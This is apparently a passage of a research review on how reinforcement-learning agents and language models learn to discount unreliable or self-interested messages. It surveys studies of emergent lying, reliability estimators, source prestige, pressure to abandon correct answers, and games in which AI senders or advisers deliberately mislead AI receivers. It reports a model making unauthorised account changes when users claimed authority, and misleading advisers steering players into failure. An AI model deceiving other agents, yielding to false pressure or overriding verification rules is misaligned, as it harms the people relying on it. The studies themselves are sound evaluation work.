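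Calvano and colleagues also show that a receiver can have reason to discount a sender that isn't trying to mislead it, because a sender sometimes tries random messages as it learns. Suppose the sender reports the state on a fine scale from 0 to 1 but picks a random message 10% of the time. When the receiver hears "0.80", it should act on 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. This discounting gives even an unbiased sender a reason to exaggerate. If the state is 0.80, the sender does better to report 0.83, which the receiver discounts to about 0.80.

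### Learning to mislead, and learning not to be misled

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a selfish agent into a team that had already learned to trust its members' messages, whereas in the experiments described above, sender and receiver learned together from the start. The agents moved around a grid, saw only their surroundings and exchanged messages with neighbours. In two of the three tasks, six agents earned points for being the first to visit a cell. In the third, sixteen agents had to reach their own goals without blocking one another.

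Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team, then replaced one member with a selfish agent, which they trained to maximize only its own reward while the others stayed fixed. The selfish agent learned to lie without being rewarded for lying. To read the messages, the researchers trained a network to reconstruct a sender's observations from what it sent. Cooperative agents' messages matched what they saw, while the selfish agent's contained false information, for example about which cells it had already covered. Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's score by 112% to 229%, depending on the task, but made no difference in an environment where the agents did not compete for resources.

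Finally, the team resumed training with the selfish agent present. The table gives the average score of a cooperative agent at each stage.

| Task | All cooperative, with messages | All cooperative, no messages | Facing the selfish agent | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage of one side | 52.9 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 22.4 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

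The fixed team was defenceless because its training had given it no incentive to discount messages. After retraining, the team recovered most of its losses, and the selfish agent did worse than when it could not send messages.

It is less clear how the team recovered. In the first task, its final score was slightly below that of a team without messages, so the agents could have stopped using messages from anyone. In the other two tasks, they did better than the team without messages, which suggests that they still used honest messages, although the scores without messages varied a lot. Even in those tasks, they may not have identified the selfish agent, because the network combined the neighbours' messages before processing them and had no separate place to mark one neighbour as untrustworthy. Retraining could also have changed how the team encoded its messages until the selfish agent's old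 lies no longer meant anything.

### Messages that nobody uses

Answering such questions requires measuring whether a receiver is listening. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. An agent shows *positive listening* if some message changes its behaviour compared with an empty message. Lowe and colleagues found that agents can show positive signalling even when no other agent is listening.

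In one study, two agents played simple games in which they acted at the same time and a payoff table determined each one's reward. Both agents could see the payoffs, which changed at random every round, and each sent a symbol before acting. After training, the symbols appeared to announce the senders' next actions. When each agent had two actions to choose from, the statistical dependence between message and action was 0.202.

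Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. This made communication impossible, yet the dependence between an agent's message and its action was 0.198. The dependence was a side effect of using the same network layers to produce both. When separate networks produced them, it fell to 0.028.

To test whether an agent responds to messages, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, give the agent each possible message in turn and record how its action probabilities change. In 89% of the two-action games, the measured influence was within 2% of its value when messages have no effect. The same was true of 99.9% of the games with eight actions. The agents lost little by ignoring the messages, because the payoffs alone predicted the other player's action about as well.

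Simpler measures can mislead. In recorded play, one agent's messages may correlate with the other's actions only because both depend on the payoffs. The correlation can also be absent when an agent does use the messages. If a partner truthfully announces its action but the best reply varies with the payoffs, each message will precede each reply equally often over many games. Switching the channel off after training can also mislead, because a network may fail on an unfamiliar input even if the messages had contained no useful information.

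A test for discounting must also compare how much the effect of changing a message differs from one sender to another. In the used-car example, the buyer should bid about €9,300 when the scrupulous seller recommends a car and €4,000 when that seller does not, so changing the message should move the bid by €5,300. A buyer that has learned to ignore the indiscriminate seller bids €7,600 whatever that seller says, which is an effect of zero. The gap between the two effects measures discounting. Correlations in recorded purchases could not establish that the buyer discounts the indiscriminate seller's messages.

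### A built-in reliability estimator

Some engineers have not waited for discounting to emerge and have built it in. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, consider a cooperative team whose messages an attacker sometimes alters on the way. They give the example of an agent that hears the target is at a certain spot when it has already searched there and found nothing. Their system, ADMAC, handles each decision in four steps:

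1. The agent updates its internal memory with its latest observation and gives each possible action a score, without using any messages.
2. For each message, a network produces a second set of scores, which shows what that message recommends given the observation.
3. A *reliability estimator* looks at the memory, the observation and the message, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1.
4. The agent multiplies each message's scores by its weight, adds them to its own scores and converts the totals into probabilities.

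Suppose an agent scores going left 1 and going right 0, and a message adds 0 to left and 2 to right. If the message has full weight, the totals are 1 and 2, and the agent goes right with 73% probability. If the message has a weight of 0.1, the totals are 1 and 0.2, and the probability falls to 31%. With no message, it would be 27%.

The estimator learns from labelled examples to predict whether a message is reliable. Yu and colleagues first train the team without attacks, then collect about 300,000 examples, mixing untouched messages with random ones and ones designed to do damage. They take the best action to be the one the agent would most probably choose if nobody had tampered with the messages. They label a message reliable if it scores that action above the average of all actions, and unreliable otherwise.

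Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on three cooperative search tasks, using four kinds of attack that the estimator had not seen in training. ADMAC finished the tasks faster overall than a standard system without defences, a system trained under attack, and one that follows the consensus of its messages. The consensus method protected agents from a few bad messages but kept them from using information that only one teammate had. When they removed the estimator and kept the rest of the design, ADMAC lost most of its protection. A hypothetical estimator that always predicted the label correctly did better than the learned one, so the labels suit this purpose.

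But the labels measure a message's usefulness rather than its credibility, because they don't capture how the sender's choice of message depends on the truth. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an altered message counts as reliable if it happens to favour the best action, and that an honest message counts as unreliable if it favours another action. By this standard, the indiscriminate seller is reliable only when the car is sound, although its recommendation is equally uninformative either way.

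The estimator couldn't learn much about a particular sender anyway, because it does not receive the sender's identity and the memory it uses stores observations but not past messages. It can check whether a message fits what the agent has seen, much as the "critical" agents in the reputation simulation did, and like them it probably misses lies that fit. It is also poor at recognizing true messages that the agent cannot check. Yu and colleagues say that reliability becomes hard to judge when messages carry unique information, which is when a receiver needs them most.

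This design has two properties that make it easier to inspect and that an ordinary trained network doesn't guarantee. Researchers can read the weight as a number, and Yu and colleagues prove that raising it always makes the agent more likely to take the action the message most recommends.

### Why discounting does not require a model of the sender

Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its goals. They note that agents can also learn to coordinate without building such models. Agents can likewise learn to discount unreliable messages without building a model of the sender.

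The receiver in Condorelli and Furlan's game is a table of 66 numbers, one for each combination of six messages and eleven actions. When the sender is heavily biased, the receiver learns to choose the same action after every message. No entry represents the sender's bias, and the receiver has no history from which to make predictions. If anything estimated the sender's reliability, it was the training process, which adjusted the entries to suit that sender.

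The used-car buyer could work the same way, with three stored bids: €9,300 when the scrupulous seller recommends a car, €4,000 when it doesn't, and €7,600 for any car from the indiscriminate seller. This buyer would pass the test for discounting with a perfect score. But if the two sellers swapped habits after training, it would keep bidding €9,300 for cars the first seller recommends, which would now be worth €7,600 on average, and so overpay by an average of €1,700. A buyer that estimated reliability from the sellers' records would correct its bids after enough purchases.

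Changing the value of a sound car, but not the sellers, is another way to distinguish a buyer that only stores bids from one that separately estimates the probability that a car is sound. If a sound car is worth €10,000 and an unsound one €4,000, a bid of €7,600 implies a probability of 0.6. An observer can calculate this, but a buyer that only stores the bid may be unable to use the probability for anything else. If the value of a sound car rose to €12,000, a buyer with a separate estimate of 0.6 could work out that it should now bid €8,800, while the buyer with stored bids would still offer €7,600 until further training changed the number.

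Cao and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to showing that an agent had learned something about the others themselves. They trained one agent against a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. In some runs each opponent had a name tag, and the agent learned a short list of numbers for each name. These lists clustered by whether the opponent was selfish or prosocial, although nobody had told the agent which was which. The clusters appeared even when the name tags did not improve the agent's results.

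The clusters reflect how opponents negotiated, not whether their messages were true. The name tags may even have led agents to attend less to messages, since the only community of prosocial agents that developed a useful language had no tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents that could recognise a prosocial partner by name had less need to attend to what it said. Each list is also tied to a name, so an agent would have no list for an eleventh opponent, even if it behaved much like one the agent already knew.

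## How language models weigh a source's standing and motives

The agents in the emergent-communication experiments learned about senders only from rewards. A language model's training text already describes car dealers, doctors and tabloids, so the model may discount even the first message from a new sender. Researchers test this by keeping a message the same and changing who sends it, what the sender stands to gain or how the message is presented.

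*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) explains that psychologists distinguish vigilance towards a source's competence from vigilance towards its motives. A used-car buyer needs both, because the seller often knows the most about the car but also has a reason to mislead. A language model could reach a sensible degree of trust by inferring from the sender's incentives what the sender would say if the claim were false. It could also follow a *prestige cue*, such as an official title or technical vocabulary, which tended to accompany trustworthy text in its training data. The two methods usually agree, so a test can tell them apart only by varying the sender's incentives independently of its standing.

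### A rational standard for advice

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, borrowed their standard from a mathematical model of how people take advice. *Under the Influence* (2026), which studies advisers in agentic tasks, cites evidence that this kind of model describes people's own inferences best. The adviser cares about a mixture of two rewards:

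joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × adviser's reward

The adviser's benevolence, λ, runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The adviser expects the listener to take its words literally and is more likely to say something if the resulting action has a high joint reward. The listener then uses Bayes's rule to infer the product's likely quality from the recommendation.

Suppose a credit card is worth 1 to the listener if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and nobody gains or loses if the adviser keeps quiet. The adviser recommends a card with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2 × joint reward)). A friend with a λ of 0.8 and no bonus gets a joint reward of 0.8 from recommending a good card and −0.8 from a bad one. A bonus worth 2 to the friend raises both rewards by 0.4. The table compares this friend with a stranger whose λ is 0.2.

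| Adviser | Bonus | Recommends a good card | Recommends a bad card | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0 | 83% | 17% | 5.0 |
| Friend | 2 | 92% | 31% | 3.0 |
| Stranger | 0 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Stranger | 2 | 97% | 94% | 1.03 |

A listener should therefore still learn something from a friend who earns a bonus, but almost nothing from a stranger who does.

### Controlled tests of motives

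Wu and colleagues first tested whether models treat deliberate advice differently from information that nobody meant to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a noisy picture contained. Another player had seen a clearer picture with the same correct answer. The model then received either that player's advice or, by "spying", the player's actual answer, and could revise its estimate.

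Both models moved less towards advice than towards spied answers, as people do. They also moved less when the players competed than when the players shared the reward. However, the instructions stated that advice did not have to be honest, so the models did not have to infer this. When the models reasoned before answering, they moved further towards the other player's number, and in three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way. People moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers.

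In the second experiment, an adviser recommended a credit card to a listener. The adviser was a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger, and would earn $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signed up, which gave sixteen combinations. Similar scenarios involved doctors paid by a drug company and estate agents on commission. Each language model rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much each adviser cared about the listener and how much the adviser would value the payment. To test whether a model's trust in a recommendation followed from its own opinion of the adviser, Wu and colleagues put the two adviser ratings into the rational standard and correlated its predictions with the model's ratings of the offer.

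For the four large models without built-in reasoning, it mostly did. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their ratings matched people's more closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Three small models scored between 0.29 and 0.61. Models trained to reason at length did worse than the four large ones. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the advice itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

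The high correlations have two further limits, unrelated to age. A correlation doesn't measure the size of a response, so a model whose ratings fell from 52 to 50 as the bonus rose could have as high a correlation as one whose ratings fell from 90 to 20. Each model also rated all sixteen advisers in one conversation, which made it obvious that the adviser and the bonus were what mattered.

### Real advertisements

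Real advertisers rarely state their fee next to their claim. Wu and colleagues gave three of the large models the transcripts of 300 sponsored messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The models again rated the product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. This time the correlation with the rational standard was between −0.01 and 0.19, depending on the model and prompt.

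Wu and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight, but never exceeded 0.31. Even with this reminder, the standard generally fitted the shortest quarter of the transcripts better than the longest. Wu and colleagues conclude that other details distract the models from the speaker's motives.

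That explanation fits the results, but the low correlations do not show that the models believed the advertisements. A model could have distrusted all 300, and nobody measured the products' true quality. Every message was sponsored, so the incentives may also have varied too little to produce a strong correlation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have used evidence of the speaker's competence, which the rational standard leaves out.

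### The look of rigour

A sender can also make a claim more persuasive by presenting it well. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, placed six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, in a workplace chat where four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains. A colleague then asked the model for its best estimate. The researchers varied how one source, usually an in-house analyst, presented its figure, and measured the model's reliance on that source with a *Source Preference Index*:

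index = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus)

The focal value is the analyst's figure, and the consensus is the average of the other three figures. Suppose the analyst reports 75% and the others report 45%, 48% and 45%, which makes the consensus 46%. A model that answers 60% scores (60 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 14/29, or about 0.48. It would score 0 by answering 46% and 1 by answering 75%.

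When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding a sound method and valid statistics to a bare claim raised the index by 0.445 on average. In the retention example, that would move the estimate by about 13 percentage points. The increase is reasonable in itself, since an analysis of 2,400 accounts deserves more weight than an unexplained number. The models also gave little weight to technical jargon that did not suit the task.

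The models were much worse at detecting impossible statistics. In one version, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, although a sample of 2,400 accounts would give roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. Across the three subjects tested, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. When Pradhan and Goley asked only which source was most credible, the models chose the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim. This suggests the models were not only moving their answers towards a precise number.

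In the retention case, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim on its own, although the same prompt also led them to criticise every valid claim. In the chat, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and even then they often endorsed the analyst. Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" in one trial and then adopted the analyst's 75%. The marketing example is weaker evidence that the models had an ability they didn't use, because no model found its flaw more than 23% of the time even in isolation.

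Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, because every model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. But their results can also be read as showing that the checklist helped models tell the two apart, because the gap between the index for valid statistics and the index for impossible ones widened in all six models. For Opus 4.5, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones, which widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.22. The checklist still reduced some justified trust, and writing it required knowing the errors in advance.

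Presentation had much less effect when other sources agreed with the analyst, partly because of how the index works. If one of the other sources in the example reported 80% instead of 45%, the consensus would rise to about 58%, and the same answer of 60% would score only 0.13. Pradhan and Goley therefore base their main conclusions on comparisons at the same level of agreement.

Disclosing conflicts of interest changed the index by only 0.018, and giving the authority in the chat a senior role made no difference. However, the disclosures were oblique, and some sounded like recommendations. In one case, the analyst's "conflict" was that the same model had predicted an earlier outbreak two weeks before official surveillance detected it. A reader could reasonably trust that analyst more. The result shows that such hints have little effect, but not how the models would respond to a plain statement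 that the analyst earns a bonus if the deal goes through.

### Official names and popular accounts

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, varied only the source named for a claim. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person, and asked which value was correct. The sources were also invented, so no model could know a particular newspaper's reputation. The researchers first measured the probability of each answer without sources, then attributed the tables to two different sources and measured the change. If a model gave an answer a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.65 when its table was attributed to a government agency and the other table to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency would be 0.15. They presented every pair in both orders because models often favour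 an answer for its position.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users below both. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the ranking. Additional training reduced this effect by up to 79% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

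It is sensible to trust a civil registry over an anonymous account on a question of nationality, because the registry is more likely to know. But a model could also prefer the registry because it habitually defers to official-sounding names. The experiment cannot distinguish these two explanations, because no source had anything to gain from a false answer and no agency spoke outside its field.

When asked directly which source they found more credible, the models did not always answer in line with their behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, they stated a stronger preference for the same source than their behaviour showed, but in 38 they stated a preference for the other source.

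### Recognising the better source and acting on it

A source's track record is a better reason to trust it than its name. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two anonymous observers and told them how often each observer's earlier reports had been correct. They then swapped the two records, changing nothing else. They asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report the model supported.

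The swap effect is the probability of choosing one report when its observer has the better record, minus the probability of choosing it when the other observer does. A model that always chooses the report from the observer with the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect |
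|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could tell which observer was more reliable, but this affected some models' choices far more than others'. Some of the models whose choices changed little relied on other evidence. GPT-5.4's choices, for example, shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from independent observations. A model's belief can also change without changing which of two reports it chooses, just as a buyer's decision at one price may not reveal its estimate of a car's value.

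Instructions helped some models use information they already had. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, the swap effect was 39 and 47 points larger when they were given an explicit principle for weighing evidence along with a structured record of it, rather than the record alone. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable improvement.

People can have the opposite problem of learning from a source even when they know it is worthless. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, an experiment published in the journal eLife, 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Their only feedback on whether they had won came from one of three computerised agents, which they knew told the truth 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

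An agent that lies half the time is as likely to report a win after a loss as after a win. Its reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, so an ideal learner would ignore them. Participants learned most from the fully truthful agent and least from this one, but they were still about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after it reported a win. This effect did not appear in an earlier version with 104 people. In the main version, people had to track three pairs of machines at once, which may have made useless reports harder to ignore. Some participants may also not have realised that lying half the time makes a report random.

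This is a reason not to treat human behaviour as the ideal for a language model. But the agents lied at random and gained nothing by it, so the experiment tests the use of known reliability rather than judgements of motive.

### Accepting corrections without yielding to pressure

A sender may also challenge an answer the model has already given. The model should give way if it was wrong, so counting how often it gives way cannot measure vigilance. For each of seven models, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, found questions the model consistently answered correctly and others it consistently answered incorrectly. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second, using the same kinds of pressure for both.

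If *H* is the share of valid corrections the model accepts and *F* the share of false ones, two numbers describe its behaviour:

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

reluctance to concede: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. Suppose one model accepts 80% of valid corrections and 50% of false ones, while another accepts 50% and 20%. Both have a *d′* of 0.84, although the second looks harder to manipulate. They differ only in *c*, which is −0.42 for the first and 0.42 for the second. A model that accepted 80% of valid corrections and 20% of false ones would have a *d′* of 1.68.

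Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling when the user was right and should be conceded to, and when the user was wrong. When the user cited a source that the model could not look up, five of the seven models conceded more readily and four became worse at telling these cases apart. The citations were real when the user was right and fabricated when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have improved. More forceful wording had little effect. Instructing models to change an answer only on checkable grounds mostly shifted how willing they were to concede, in either direction, and made only one better at telling the cases apart.

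A high *d′* does not prove that a model judged the user's message well. The model may have been less sure of its wrong answers, and so more willing to abandon them no matter who objected. Basta and colleagues therefore treat *d′* as a measure of behaviour on the chosen questions.

They also tested the models as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers in conversation. Ministral 3B broke it mainly when users claimed authority. A model's readiness to abandon correct answers therefore did not predict whether it would make unauthorised changes, perhaps because the rule specified exactly which evidence to rely on.

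### Separating prestige from incentives

Of these studies, only Wu and colleagues' clearly separates a source's standing from its incentives. In the circle-counting game, the other player stayed anonymous while the rewards changed. In the credit-card test, every adviser appeared with every bonus, so the bonus's effect can be measured separately for each relationship. Measured this way, the four large models without built-in reasoning had correlations of at least 0.97 with the benchmark, so their discounting in these scenarios cannot be only a response to who was speaking. Pradhan and Goley also varied seniority and conflicts of interest independently, but the disclosures they used were too vague to separate the two effects clearly. Zhang and colleagues removed prestige by using anonymous observers, and varied the observers' records instead of their motives.

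A model's response to incentives can be a learned association. People often write warnings about commissions and referral fees, so a model might trust any recommendation less if it mentions a large payment, without working out how the payment affects the adviser. In Wu and colleagues' scenarios, the adviser's payment always depended on the sale, so a model would be expected to trust the recommendation less whether it relied on this association or reasoned about the adviser's incentives.

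Paying the adviser regardless of what it recommends would distinguish a model that reasons about incentives from one that has only learned to discount paid advice. In the earlier example, the friend's bonus of 2 for recommending reduced the likelihood ratio from 5 to 3. If the friend receives the same bonus for keeping quiet, the payment no longer favours a recommendation, and the ratio should return to 5. A model that reasons about incentives would then weigh the advice as it did without the bonus, while the other would still discount it.

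## Language-model agents facing senders who gain from being believed

In the experiments with credit cards and conflicting reports, researchers wrote the messages and the models only judged them. An agent that buys, hires or settles claims for someone may instead face another agent that decides what to say, what to leave out and how to argue, and that can anticipate what the receiver will check.

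### A game with partly checkable claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game that combines cheap talk with verifiable claims. One language model plays the sender and another plays the receiver. In the used-car version, a seller knows 12 or 24 attributes of a car, each with a value from 0 to 4. The buyer can check half of them, such as the completeness of the service record, but not the rest, such as ride comfort. Two other versions apply the same rules to the attributes of a job applicant or an insurance claim.

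Each episode has three steps:

1. The seller states values for as many attributes as it likes, true or false, and adds a short argument in ordinary prose.
2. The buyer may pay to check some of the attributes. The limit is two to four checks when there are 12 attributes and three to eight when there are 24. Some checks give noisy results.
3. The buyer estimates every attribute, including those the seller left out.

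The payoffs are:

seller's payoff = persuasion − cost of claims

buyer's payoff = accuracy − cost of checks

Persuasion is a weighted average over the attributes. On some attributes, the seller scores only if the buyer's estimate is exactly right. On the others, the seller scores more the higher the estimate is, whatever the true value. Accuracy is one minus the buyer's weighted average error. Both players know the weights, the prices, which attributes the seller wants to inflate, and how the attributes tend to go together. For example, a powerful engine usually comes with poor fuel economy, so a buyer that checks the engine also learns something about a fuel claim it cannot check.

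Lying about a checkable attribute is risky for the seller. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the seller's claims, the seller's persuasion score drops to zero and the buyer's accuracy counts as 1, however bad the buyer's estimates are.

Suppose the service record carries a tenth of the weight, and without a check the buyer would misjudge it by 2 points out of 4. That error would lose the buyer 0.1 × 2/4 = 0.05, so avoiding it justifies a check only if the check costs less than 0.05. But a buyer whose accuracy would otherwise be 0.84 also gains 0.16 by exposing a single lie, so it has a reason to check the claim most likely to be false, even if the attribute hardly matters.

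Five models played both roles against one another: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-4.1 mini. Each pairing played 90 episodes in the small setting (12 attributes) and 90 in the large one (24). Mahmud and colleagues described the receivers with four measures, all weighted by the importance of the attributes:

- *Skepticism* is the weight of the claims that the receiver's final estimate departs from.
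- *Paranoia* counts only those departures where the claim was true.
- *Pessimism* is how far the receiver puts omitted attributes below their average in the prior.
- *Judgment* is how accurate the final estimates are.

Suppose a car has four equally important attributes. The seller truthfully rates the brakes 4 and the tyres 3, falsely rates the comfort 4, and doesn't say whether anyone smoked in the car. A buyer that rates the brakes 3, the tyres 3 and the comfort 2 has a skepticism of 0.5 and a paranoia of 0.25. If it also rates the omitted attribute below the prior average, its pessimism is positive.

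The example also shows a weakness in the first two measures. When a buyer lowers a 4 to a 3 because the seller has a motive to exaggerate, the measures count this as full disbelief, even though theory recommends the adjustment.

### Similar accuracy at very different prices

The table gives the receivers' results in the small setting, averaged over all five senders.

| Receiver | Judgment | Spending on checks | Payoff | Skepticism | Paranoia |
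|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The five models' judgment scores are almost the same, but their payoffs range from 0.56 to −0.20. Nearly all of that gap comes from spending on checks. GPT-4.1 mini, the only model without built-in reasoning, spent almost four times as much on checks as GPT-5 mini and was no more accurate. A ranking by payoff therefore mostly shows which models stopped checking at the right time.

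The paper defines judgment inconsistently. The printed formula adds up the distances between the estimates and the truth, so a low score would be good, but the text treats high scores as good. The text is correct, because in both settings each receiver's payoff equals its judgment minus its spending, to within 0.01. The reported figure must therefore be one minus the error.

If the judgment score is the accuracy term of the payoff, it presumably includes the full marks a receiver gets for exposing a lie. A receiver that checks often will expose more lies, so GPT-4.1 mini's score of 0.83 may overstate how accurate its own estimates were.

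Skepticism minus paranoia gives the weight of the false claims that a receiver rejected, which was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.34 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 mini also rejected far fewer true claims (0.05 against 0.22). So GPT-4.1 mini, which had the lowest payoff, separated true claims from false ones best, probably because it had paid to check so many of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest payoff but rejected the most true claims. Neither result is strong evidence of how well a model can judge a claim it has not checked.

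More specifically, the theory predicts that a buyer should readily believe claims about attributes the seller wants it to judge accurately, and discount claims about attributes the seller wants to inflate. The game could test this, but Mahmud and colleagues report skepticism only for all claims combined, so we cannot tell whether the models treated the two kinds of claim differently.

They conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Kimi K2 was among the best senders but a weak receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was a strong receiver but earned the lowest payoff as a sender. The inverse relationship holds among the four reasoning models, whose average payoffs in the two roles have a correlation of about −0.6, but including GPT-4.1 mini, which did poorly in both roles, changes the correlation to about +0.3. Five models are too few to establish a trade-off between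 persuading and resisting persuasion, and the results for game-playing advisers below suggest the opposite.

### Changing what the receiver can check

Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. In a cheap-talk version, the sender could make claims without penalty and the receiver could not check them. In a disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender chose to mention.

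With no checks, the sender lied much more, about both checkable and uncheckable attributes. The receiver became more pessimistic and rejected more true claims, and its judgment was at its worst. With full disclosure, the sender mostly stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable attributes instead, and the receiver's judgment was at its best.

These shifts go in the direction theory predicts. However, the cheap-talk version made claims both free and uncheckable, so some of the extra lying may have occurred because claims were free, not because they were uncheckable. A single pairing also cannot show whether other receivers would adjust the same way.

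The receivers appear weakest at interpreting omissions. In theory, a receiver should lower its estimate of an attribute when a sender who wants it to look good leaves it out. In the large setting, senders omitted attributes making up at least half of the total weight, yet Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1 mini on average estimated the omitted attributes at about their prior mean, as if the omissions carried no information. This is partly excusable, because stating a value carries a penalty for the sender, which gives it an innocent reason to omit unimportant attributes, and because the sender has no incentive to inflate the estimates of some attributes. Determining how pessimistic the receivers should have been would require the average true value of the omitted attributes.

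Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve Grok 4.1 Fast as a receiver without retraining it. For each episode, they found which of the five receivers had earned the most against the same sender. They then calculated how often these winners checked each kind of claim and how much they spent. They added these statistics to Grok's instructions, along with a spending cap 25% above the winners' average.

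In the large setting, Grok's spending fell by about 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%. In the small setting, its payoff rose by less than 1%. The gain came mainly because the method taught Grok to buy fewer checks, which matters when checks cost money. Grok's judgment did not get worse, but there is no sign that it learned to read messages better.

### Advisers that want the agent to fail

A MixTalk seller's goal is to make some estimates high and others accurate. *Under the Influence* studies advisers with a single goal, comparing one that tries to make the receiver fail with one that tries to help.

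The first version of the study, from February 2026, used the puzzle game Sokoban. The player must push boxes onto goal squares and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One model played, with a limit of twice the number of moves in the shortest solution, and another advised it in plain language. The researchers gave the adviser the solution so that its persuasiveness would not depend on its skill at the game. Misleading advisers used the solution to steer the player into a dead end or waste its moves.

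Across ten puzzles and five models, players solved 88% with a helpful adviser and 37% with a misleading one. Skill at the puzzles gave little protection against misleading advice. Grok 4 Fast solved 98% alone but about a quarter when an adviser tried to mislead it. In this game, GPT-5 was both the hardest model to mislead and the most effective misleading adviser. It solved all the puzzles alone and 88% with misleading advice.

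The study scores vigilance by adding a point when a player follows good advice or resists bad advice and subtracting one when it does the opposite. It then divides the total by the number of trials that could show a difference. A trial does not count if, for example, the player fails with a misleading adviser but would have failed anyway. A player that always follows advice or always ignores it cannot get a perfect score, as long as the counted trials include both good and bad advice.

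Telling the models that the adviser might be trying to mislead them helped some far more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.03 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. Grok 4 Fast's rose from −0.42 to −0.06, so its wrong responses to advice still slightly outnumbered its right ones in the trials that counted toward the score.

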